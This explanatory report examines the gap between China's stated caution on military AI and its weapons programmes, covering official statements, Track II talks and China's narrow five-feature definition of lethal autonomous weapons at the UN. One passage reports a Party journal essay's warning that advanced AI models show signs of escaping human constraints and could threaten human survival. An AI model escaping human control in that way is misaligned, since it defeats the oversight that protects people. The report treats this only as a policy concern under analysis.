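# China's Military AI: Stated Caution, Actual Procurement and How Western Analysts Judge the Gap

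## What the dispute is about

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, intelligence work and the software that helps commanders make decisions. Meanwhile, Chinese officials warn foreign audiences that military AI could set off an arms race, and they call for people to keep control over the use of force. Western analysts disagree about what this combination shows about Beijing's intentions. The answer matters to any government choosing between negotiating limits with China and arming against it.

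Gregory Allen, an American analyst, described the contradiction in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drawing partly on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, Allen found that Chinese officials and government reports had begun to voice concern, in several diplomatic forums, about AI arms races and the need for new norms. Yet he also found that most of the leadership saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and was "aggressively pursuing it". In September 2018 a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. A month later, a major general at the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, named intelligent technology as a means of narrowing the gap with the world's most advanced militaries. Chinese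 firms were already exporting armed drones with a good deal of autonomy.

Allen wrote that China's conduct ran counter to its stated goal of avoiding an arms race, but he did not conclude that the officials were lying. States, he noted, have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. A paper that China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018 troubled him most. In his view, it backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. He also had the impression that Chinese AI researchers worried less about the issue than their Western counterparts, though he had little evidence for it. He cautioned that China's leadership is a large group with diverse views, so any general statement about what "it" believes will oversimplify.

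### Who commands the PLA, and what it wants from AI

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, whose general secretary, Xi Jinping, heads the Central Military Commission. In July 2026 he told the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, that the Party must keep "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). In the same speech he called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an intelligent military system. The pursuit that Allen described in 2019 is still official policy.

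The Commission has the final word on how far commanders may rely on software, but five of the six other members Xi appointed in 2022 have gone, as Jaehwan Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* (Mahmud, 2026) reports that China's legislature voted out the latest two on 28 August 2026. They were Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The only remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection, which handles loyalty and corruption cases, and Lim points out that he has never commanded troops in the field.

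PLA planners divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization means modern equipment. Informatization means connecting that equipment through sensors, computers and communications, roughly what the American military calls network-centric warfare. Intelligentization means building AI into weapons, command and intelligence. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, explained the step from informatization to intelligentization in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017): networks had given the PLA more data than it could process, and AI offered a way to turn that data into usable information at machine speed. The stages overlap in practice. The PLA's goal for 2027, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), is to speed up the "integrated development" of all three.

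No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare. An article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, traces the term's first official use to China's 2019 defence white paper. It cites as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University, who describes it as integrated warfare that uses intelligent weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. This definition is broad enough to cover a logistics program as well as an attack drone, so readers can infer little from the label alone about what the PLA is buying or why.

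Civilian policy supports the same effort. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Most of the plan concerns research, products and talent, but Kania found that its intended applications include support for military command decisions, war-gaming and simulation, and defence equipment. Allen observed that the plan does not address arms races, although it promises international cooperation on AI laws and rules.

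Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Kania writes that the government has civilian and defence industries share resources and sets up standing links among the PLA, arms makers, private companies and academia. The aim is to strengthen the military and the economy together. She expected the policy to give the PLA quicker access to private advances in AI. The Department of War is less impressed by the results so far, and still describes a defence sector dominated by state-owned companies with little incentive to become more efficient. Xi still supports the idea, though Xinhua's Chinese account of the July 2026 session does not contain the phrase "military-civil fusion". In that account, he calls "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" the necessary path to military modernization and asks for close coordination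 between military and civilian authorities. The policy makes China's purposes harder to judge from outside, because a vision system that a company develops for shops or cars may end up in a weapon without any public decision to arm.

Much of the PLA's interest in AI comes from its plans for fighting the United States. American forces depend on networks that connect satellites, radars, aircraft and headquarters. According to Kania, the PLA has developed weapons against the weak points of those networks since the 1990s. PLA-affiliated texts that the Department of War cites recommend degrading an enemy's command, communications and sensor systems early in a conflict. An enemy whose network fails may still have its ships and aircraft but cannot coordinate them.

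AI matters here because this kind of attack is first of all an information problem. The attacker has to combine reports from many sensors, work out which radar or relay the rest of the system depends on, and strike it before it moves. The PLA's "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, relies on big data and AI for much of this work, to process information fast enough for commanders to find and exploit weak points in the American system. The PLA must also expect the Americans to attack its networks, which is presumably one reason it wants drones that keep working when their links fail. The Department of War bases this account of a prospective opponent largely on that opponent's writings, which are good evidence of what PLA planners want and weaker evidence of what the force can do.

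### Why intentions have to be inferred

China does not publish its top-level military strategy or its spending on weapons procurement and military research, and what it does publish must be interpreted with care. Lim, who studied years of articles on AI in the PLA's official newspaper, argues that because nothing appears there without authorization, the paper's repeated promise to keep human commanders in charge is evidence of an institutional commitment but cannot prove sincerity. Equipment is also ambiguous evidence of intent, since a drone that can defend a coast can usually attack one too.

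Analysts therefore reason from behaviour, using a few terms from international relations. In an *arms race*, rival states build up their arms in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. A state that replaces worn-out equipment on its own schedule is modernizing, even if its neighbours dislike the result. China's case has elements of both. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the 2010s that sought a military edge through AI and robotics, and Kania found them worried about a "generational gap" with American forces. But intelligentization is also the next step in a programme that the PLA would have some reason to pursue whatever Washington did.

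A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they arm in turn. In the nuclear case, Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help the United States find and destroy China's missiles in a crisis, according to a New York Times report that a Bulgarian news site summarized in *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*. Xi began expanding the nuclear force about a decade ago so that enough weapons would survive a first strike, and Chinese military institutes are now studying whether AI can help protect them. Washington sees the same measures as a growing arsenal combined with military AI. The dilemma can arise even if neither government has aggressive aims. Kania, in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), describes the "intense concern" that the PLA's advanced weapons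 cause among China's neighbours and competitors. Qi (2021), in *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*, published in a Peking University journal, treats growing reliance on AI as common to both militaries.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that has no consequences for the speaker and so reveals little. A government can say it opposes an arms race just as easily whether or not it intends to race. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that studies based on Beijing's public statements invite the objection that those statements are cheap talk.

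A *costly signal* is an act that a state with other intentions would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles in front of each other's inspectors. A government that planned to use such missiles would not have given them up to make a good impression.

These terms make it possible to explain why a state can fear an arms race and still buy the weapons. Suppose there are two kinds of state, each facing a rival that may or may not arm, and each ranking the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The wary state would rather neither side armed than both did, while the ambitious state expects to win a race and prefers to have one.

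| Outcome | Wary state | Ambitious state |
|---|---|---|
| It arms, the rival does not | 4 | 4 |
| Neither arms | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| The rival arms, it does not | 1 | 1 |

The wary state does better by arming whatever the rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. The ambitious state also does better by arming in either case, so both will buy AI weapons. Both can also tell a conference that they deplore arms races, though only the wary state will mean it. An observer who sees only their speeches and purchases cannot tell them apart.

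A binding agreement that stops both sides could show whether a state is wary or ambitious. The wary state gains from it, moving from 2 to 3, while the ambitious state loses and should refuse. This is why analysts give weight to what China will accept in arms control talks. It is also why the 2018 paper makes Allen uneasy, since supporting a ban that would constrain nobody doesn't show which kind of state China is, even if the support comes as a treaty proposal. Refusing a real ban would not settle the matter either, because a wary state will also turn down a treaty that its rival could break in secret. One senior PLA scholar told Allen that he favoured something like arms control, but added that AI "cannot be monitored easily".

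The table also treats a state as a single mind, which Allen warned against, and some analysts think the gap exists because a state isn't one. Four explanations of the gap have been proposed. The first is that China's stated caution is insincere, meant to win approval and perhaps slow its rivals while it arms. The second is that the worry is sincere but competition with the United States overrides it, as it would for the wary state. The third is that different institutions make the statements and buy the weapons, so the officers who place the orders never have to act on the concerns that diplomats voice. The fourth is that the caution was never mainly about arms races, and that when Chinese leaders insist on human control they are thinking of who commands the army and whether it obeys the Party.

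## What Chinese officials say about military AI

The table gives the main public statements by Chinese officials from 2018 and 2026. Sorting them by audience is a rough way to check whether officials call for caution only to impress foreigners, since they would then have little reason to raise the subject at home.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2018 | Fu Ying, senior legislator | International relations conference in China | AI threatens mankind, and states should cooperate against the threat |
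| September 2018 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Chinese government, in a published white paper | Avoid AI arms races |
| 24 October 2018 | Major General Ding Xiangrong, Central Military Commission | Xiangshan Forum, Beijing (Chinese and foreign) | Use AI to catch up with the leading militaries |
| 25 October 2018 | Zeng Yi, defence executive | Xiangshan Forum, Beijing (Chinese and foreign) | Growing military use of AI is inevitable |
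| 15 April 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Readers of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | The Iran conflict shows what AI will do to warfare |
| May 2026 | Meng Xiangqing, head of delegation | Shangri-La Dialogue, Singapore | Humans must have the final say over weapons |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | International AI conference, Shanghai | Heed the risks and keep AI controllable |
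| 30 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Politburo | Make more military use of unmanned intelligent technology |
| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan, essayist | Readers of *Qiushi* | AI could escape control and threaten human survival |

Xi's two July speeches fit the idea that China has one message for foreigners and another for home, but much of the other evidence does not. Some of the cautious statements had Chinese readers, and the boldest prediction about autonomous weapons was made at a forum that foreigners attended.

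### Caution in front of foreigners

In July 2018, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, was vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In a speech that month, which Allen quotes, she said Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new [AI] technology to mankind". She wanted countries to prevent the threat together and said China hoped to lead in creating the norms. Chinese audiences heard this kind of talk from her too. According to EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, the researcher Lora Saalman spoke that week on three panels about AI, all in Chinese and chaired by figures such as Fu.

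Fu did not think caution would stop the development of AI weapons. At another Tsinghua University forum, covered by Sarah Zheng for the South China Morning Post, she cited experts who considered the weaponisation of AI "inevitable" and concluded that governments had to find a suitable way to govern it. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), citing a study she wrote for Tsinghua, attributes to her the view that a technological lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. Someone who thinks AI weapons are dangerous, that they are coming anyway and that the leader will win has good reason to support both international norms and weapons purchases. Her position resembles that of the wary state in the payoff table.

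The association wrote its paper in English for the Stanley Center, an American foundation. It compared military AI to electricity, which nobody could forbid a country to use. It expected an "algorithm race" between the AI powers and thought an agreement to control algorithms unlikely because relations between the major powers were so poor. It also said that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out". Such a paper would do little for a government that only wanted to look peaceful. But the association does not speak for the government, and foreigners who come to believe that control is hopeless may stop asking China to accept it.

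The 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, was advice to its own superiors, though it is easy to mistake for messaging aimed at foreigners. The academy's priorities may have changed since then. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, wrote in *Qiushi* in May 2026 that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for China. That view is compatible with the white paper's, and an essay on technological competition is unlikely to discuss arms control.

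Meng Xiangqing's remarks are the clearest recent example of a Chinese official addressing foreigners on military AI. Meng led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. According to Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, he said that humans must make the final decision over weapon systems and that China opposed developing or using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. He warned that scenes from *The Terminator* could become real if algorithms controlled matters of life and death. Xinhua (2025) reported that participants at the previous year's World Peace Forum in Beijing widely shared the principle of human control.

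Meng committed China to less than his tone suggests. He objected to weapons that lack human control but did not explain how much control is enough, or whether a person who can cancel an attack has as much control as one who orders it. He supported a legally binding agreement "when conditions are mature", without saying what the conditions were or who would judge them. He also worried that large AI models were playing a growing part in wartime decisions, although China's own 2017 development plan lists support for military command among the uses of AI. He cited the position paper on military AI that China filed at the UN as proof of China's active role.

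Seven weeks later Xi gave the keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which was also an international meeting on AI governance. One of the four proposals in his speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (Xi, 2026), was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears advanced AI will escape human control, cited the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

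### Ambition at home and in mixed company

Speakers at the Xiangshan Forum in October 2018, a Chinese event with foreign guests, were open about their ambitions. Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the Central Military Commission's general office, set out the goal of catching up through intelligent technology. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, went much further the next day, predicting that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlegrounds and that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He said AI might even replace the current command structure, "dominated by humans", with one dominated by an "AI cluster".

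Zeng's forecast was close to the opposite of what Meng promised in Singapore eight years later. Zeng was an executive with products to sell, and his forecast was not government policy. But a state trying to hide its ambitions from foreigners would probably not have let a leading arms maker announce them at its own forum. The episode is easier to explain if diplomats and weapons makers do different jobs and nobody makes them agree in public.

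Xi's statements carry more weight than a general's or an executive's. In October 2018 he led a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting at which the leadership hears from outside experts. In Allen's account of the published remarks, Xi spoke about national strength, saying that China should march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and control the core technologies itself. The session of 30 July 2026 dealt with the armed forces. After a lecture by Sun Zheng of the Commission's strategic planning office, Xi called combat capability the ultimate test of modernization and, in that context, asked for more unmanned intelligent technology.

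Xinhua published the Chinese account of that session at midday on 31 July and an English one about three and a half hours later. The sentence on AI is almost the same in both, except that the Chinese account uses *zhinenghua*, the PLA's word for "intelligentized", and the English version says "intelligent military system". A foreign reader who did not know the term could miss that Xi was repeating established PLA doctrine, but the English version does include his order to build the system.

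The Chinese and English texts differ more in other passages. The Chinese account deals with politics first and includes Xi's call for deeper ideological rectification to ensure that the gun always obeys the Party. The English text puts combat capability before loyalty and corruption, and omits both the call for rectification and the paragraph on integrating civilian and military strategy. Xinhua may have cut that paragraph because Washington has used military-civil fusion to justify restrictions on Chinese technology, or because it was shortening a long text for readers with little interest in Chinese administration.

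Neither version mentions the risks of AI, arms races or human control of weapons. Xi had urged an international audience in Shanghai to take the risks seriously only 13 days earlier, so this pair of statements best supports the view that the caution is meant for foreigners. However, the two meetings had different subjects, and the Politburo accounts are summaries that may leave things out. The PLA's own newspaper has also repeatedly told its readers that human commanders will stay in charge, so human control is not a taboo subject at home.

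Officials also addressed both audiences about the wars of the 2020s. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, wrote in *Qiushi* about AI in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. According to a translation by the research firm Trivium China (2026), he wrote that AI had helped to fuse intelligence, support decisions and recognise targets, and that this showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilization. He also listed the great-power technology contest among six kinds of threat facing China. Speaking in Singapore six weeks later, Meng used recent conflicts to argue for international rules, whereas Chen discussed them as dangers to China, from which a reader could as easily conclude that the PLA needs the same tools.

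### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest warning of 2026 came in an essay on global AI governance, published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, a journal for Party members. It was signed Qing Yuan, with no title or institution. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster, they might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

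Just before this passage, Qing Yuan wrote that the deployment of autonomous combat platforms was accelerating, that intelligent command systems were shortening the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan added that existing international law does not fit autonomous weapons well and that there are no clear rules about who is responsible when such weapons commit a war crime. Qing Yuan did not exempt China from any of this, but did not mention the PLA either.

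*Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence against the view that Chinese caution is only for foreigners, because Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, and a false alarm there could mislead the people who carry out policy.

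The essay may matter less than it appears to. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst". The intended audience is unclear too, because the essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and foreign governments also read *Qiushi*. But on 27 November, after the summit, the journal's website published a shorter piece that repeated the warning word for word. The repetition makes an editor's slip unlikely and suggests the warning was more than preparation for one meeting.

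Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the diagnosis. The essay blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says have destroyed the trust needed to control military AI. It calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but not for slowing down. It recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons and says cooperation should begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of these proposals would require the PLA to give anything up, and a state that planned to arm at full speed could accept them all.

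The warning about runaway AI was also less new in China than it may have seemed. In a briefing for top Chinese officials, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, the speaker described a camp that considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible trigger for a third world war. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that by September 2026 policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. A government safety framework also warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

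Senior officials don't all share that fear, or at least don't all rank it first. Two months before the *Qiushi* essay, Chen Yixin published an article on AI risk that did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). Chen worried first about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" upsetting social stability, and then about cyberattacks. These priorities are unsurprising for a security minister, and they support the idea that Chinese caution has a lot to do with the Party's hold on society. Neither Chen's fear of disorder nor Qing Yuan's fear of runaway machines is mainly about an arms race.

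### What they say in private

Many of the diplomats and PLA think tank scholars whom Allen met in 2018 agreed with Fu that AI was a shared danger. They were speaking privately, so they were probably more candid than officials are in speeches. One official feared that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks no casualties may be more willing to attack. Others thought misreadings and accidental escalation would become more likely without settled norms for using such systems. Qing Yuan made much the same point about escalation in a Party journal eight years later.

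The PLA scholar who told Allen that he favoured something like arms control was thinking of AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He considered AI harder to limit than earlier weapons because it is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. This could be an honest specialist admitting the weak point of his own proposal, or an early excuse for not reaching an agreement. Because his identity is unknown, nobody can check what he did next.

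Allen's Chinese contacts told him that military AI frightened them, but also that it was their best chance to overtake the United States. A think tank scholar told him that China expected the United States to spend too much on maintaining mature systems, such as aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, and too little on the new ones that would make them obsolete. Allen calls China's approach a "leapfrog" strategy, in which the country that is behind skips a generation of equipment.

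Interviews of this kind have several weaknesses. Allen met people who attend conferences and whose employers let them talk to Americans. He also met heads of military AI research organizations, but he attributes the worries to diplomats, scholars and unnamed officials. Scholars do not decide what the army buys. Anonymity lets people speak more freely, but readers cannot tell the speakers' rank or check their words against their later conduct. Allen's contacts also knew he would report their remarks in Washington. They could expect readers in Beijing as well, because Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translate American think tank reports.

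The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy avoids the problem of anonymity. It is a "Track II" exchange, meaning that experts and former officials meet without formally representing their governments. The Tsinghua center counts 14 rounds since October 2019, along with progress reports and three studies of AI terms from each side. Agreeing on terms matters because the two governments cannot negotiate about "human control" if they mean different things by it.

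*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains short essays by four participants. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the first, about crises that start when a military AI system fails or when a government uses one provocatively. Sun Chenghao, one of the two Chinese authors, warned of an "intelligentized arms race" and proposed that governments give notice before deploying AI systems, report on operations afterwards and simulate crises together. Sun also wanted the United States, China and others to declare some military uses of AI off limits.

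Sun is most useful on what "human control", a phrase Chinese officials often repeat, could mean in practice. Engineers distinguish systems in which a person approves each action ("in the loop"), those a person supervises and can stop ("on the loop"), and those that run with nobody involved ("out of the loop"). Sun would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some reconnaissance and logistics systems run alone. By that standard, a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches would still count as under human control. Sun also admitted that in many systems people formally approve actions but have little real chance to intervene. A military could therefore technically keep Meng's promise by having an operator approve whatever the software proposes.

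Xiao Qian, the other Chinese author, described the rivalry as a security dilemma. Xiao discussed American export controls, blacklists and alliances in detail, but mentioned China's military rise only briefly and no PLA weapons. Xiao wrote that both governments should set clear red lines and cooperate in low-sensitivity areas. *Qiushi* later used the same phrase. This may mean that scholars' ideas reach the Party's editors, or that both were following an established line. The texts alone cannot show which.

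Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, responded for the American side by raising the same problem the PLA scholar had raised in 2018. Arms control is difficult when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian equipment. AI adds to the difficulty because the same software may run on both military and civilian networks, and a drone with AI looks like one without it. Inspections close enough to tell the difference could expose secrets that neither military wants to share. Kahl suggested that the two sides notify each other of exercises with AI systems and require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea and in the air. He did not ask for a treaty.

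Track II talks can easily drift towards subjects that require few concessions. When the Tsinghua center met Brookings in Munich in February 2026, one of the main topics was the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, which both governments can condemn without giving up a weapon. The signed essays are better evidence than anonymous quotations, because readers can hold the authors to them. But Sun and Xiao write as scholars, and their publications with Brookings show how far Chinese experts can go in public, not what the Central Military Commission would accept.

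## What China has defined, signed and refused in arms control talks

In arms control talks, diplomats have to define terms in writing, vote, and sign or decline texts drafted by other governments. Since 2016 China has told other states that it favours a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty it describes would cover very few of them.

### How the Geneva talks work

Most of China's record in these talks comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has 128 parties. Its detailed rules are in five protocols on particular dangers, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and a ban on autonomous weapons would probably become a sixth. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which is open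 to every interested state. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. The work is slow. The group had ten days of meetings in 2026, according to the chair's opening remarks (United Nations, 2026).

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Russia has used this power most visibly. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the parties cut the 2019 expert talks from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence. Acheson's *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022) reports that in March 2022 Russia refused to let the group meet formally, arguing that sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel, and used up two of the five days.

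The consensus rule limits what China's positions can prove, because a single objection can block an agreement. In April 2018, China was one of 26 states that supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it at the time. With five states openly opposed, China could back a ban knowing that none would follow soon. Its support may have been sincere, but it did not require China to give anything up.

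There is also a respectable case for consensus. A ban that the strongest military powers refused to join would not cover most of the relevant weapons, and China, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW. China's *Working paper* (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons and included "adhering to consensus-building" among its proposals. The consensus rule gives every party a veto, so China and the other parties all have good reason to like it.

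### The five features

China first asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons in December 2016. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* backed a legally binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. It warned that autonomous weapons would make wars cheaper, easier to start and more frequent, and could not effectively tell soldiers from civilians. In November 2017, China supported neither of two weaker alternatives, a political declaration and a code of conduct, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that reports from the meetings.

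The paper that China filed in April 2018 was more guarded. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that the filing did not repeat the call for a treaty and only stressed the need to consider how general legal norms apply. China also wrote that no "pre-set premises" should impede the development of AI. The delegation expressed support for a ban a few days later, on 13 April, when it announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new protocol. Allen's account mistakenly treats that support as part of the paper.

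When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. The blinding laser protocol is a precedent for this limit, since it prohibits using and transferring the weapons but not manufacturing them. The limit still matters a great deal for software-driven weapons, because a state could design, test and stockpile them without breaking the ban, and other states would have to trust it not to use them in a war. Kania noticed that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

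In the April paper, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** There is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
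5. **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The PLA defines AI weapons much more broadly. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A typical weapon of this kind would lack the fourth feature, because it distinguishes its targets, and so would not be a lethal autonomous weapon under the diplomats' definition. The two texts had different purposes and appeared seven years apart, and Kania acknowledges that the PLA's thinking has changed since 2011. She also suggests that the diplomats and the military may approach the matter differently.

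### A drone that the ban would miss

An operator could launch a small drone with an explosive warhead to search a square of territory, ten kilometres on each side, for mobile radars. The drone would choose a radar and dive on it without human approval, though the operator could call it back until the last seconds. It would count as an autonomous weapon under the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces. That definition covers any weapon system designed to select and engage targets without the need for human intervention after activation. The drone would not count under China's five features.

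| Feature | What China's definition requires | The drone | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough payload to kill | Carries an explosive warhead | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control at any point in the task | The operator sets the area, launches it and can intervene | No |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | The operator can recall it | No |
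| Indiscriminate effect | It kills whatever the conditions or the target | It attacks only what its software classes as a radar | No |
| Evolution | It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | Its software stays the same throughout the flight | No |

The ban covers only weapons with all five features, and the drone has one. Its recall function alone would exclude it. Kania made the same point in 2018 about a failsafe that shuts a weapon down when it malfunctions.

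If the manufacturer removed the recall function and the drone flew out of radio range after launch, it would arguably gain the second and third features, since nobody could intervene or stop it. It would still escape the ban because it hunts only radars and does not learn. Poor accuracy would hardly change this. A drone that mistook a school bus for a radar truck one time in ten would be a terrible weapon, but it would still be designed to distinguish between targets, while China's fourth feature describes a machine that kills regardless of target.

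If the manufacturer also lets it attack anything that moves, any army that used it this way near civilians would break the laws of war, which already forbid indiscriminate attacks. With the last feature added, its own commander could not predict it, aim it or call it off, and it might attack the troops who launched it. Giving up such a weapon would be no sacrifice, because few armies would want one.

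### Whether the definition widened

In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a paper on military AI in general to the CCW's five-yearly review conference. It was China's first paper on regulating military AI, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021). China Daily reported that China asked all countries to keep their weapon systems under human control and to prevent AI from deciding on the use of weapons. China also wrote that nobody should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, which Asia Times likened to a no-first-use pledge.

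The 2021 paper therefore covered much more than the five features, including software that never fires anything, but it was much vaguer. A critic at The Next Web (2021) complained that China had not mentioned restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That complaint can be consistent with China's call for human control, because such a call can leave open how much control is enough, as Meng's did.

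China came closer to an answer in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined the unacceptable ones by the same five features, in nearly the same words, and suggested a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It also said the features should "include but not [be] limited to" these five. Adding features would narrow the ban, because a weapon would need to have all of them to be covered.

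So the ban did not widen between 2018 and 2022, but China's position on weapons outside it changed. In 2018 China held that a weapon lacking any one of the features was not a lethal autonomous weapon and fell outside the scope of the talks. In 2022 it accepted that such weapons raise problems too. China wrote that acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control, comply with the laws of war, and be of a kind that people can suspend "at any time".

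The drone with the recall function would meet that last condition while its radio link worked. But if an enemy jammed the link, the operator could no longer suspend the drone, and it would no longer meet the condition if it went on to attack. The PLA has reason to want drones that keep working without a link, so China would give up a useful capability if it accepted its own condition as a binding rule.

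China's 2022 paper lets countries decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation", and mainly recommends training, ethical norms and exchanges of experience. China added that the international community could make ethical norms a priority. In 2017, its delegates had refused a code of conduct as an alternative to a treaty.

Some weapons also fall into neither category. A drone that nobody can recall, but that attacks only radars and does not learn, does not count as "unacceptable", because it lacks two of the five features. It does not count as "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. China has proposed no rule for weapons of this kind, although most of the argument is about them.

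Other proposals draw the line elsewhere. Seven European states suggested in 2022 that the parties outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest, according to Reaching Critical Will. That ban would also miss the recallable drone. But it would apply whether or not a weapon learned or killed indiscriminately, so it should cover some weapons that China's would not. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. Its proposal could allow a drone to hunt radars, within limits, but would prohibit the same drone from hunting soldiers. China asked the group in 2022 to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, but did not use the distinction in its own ban.

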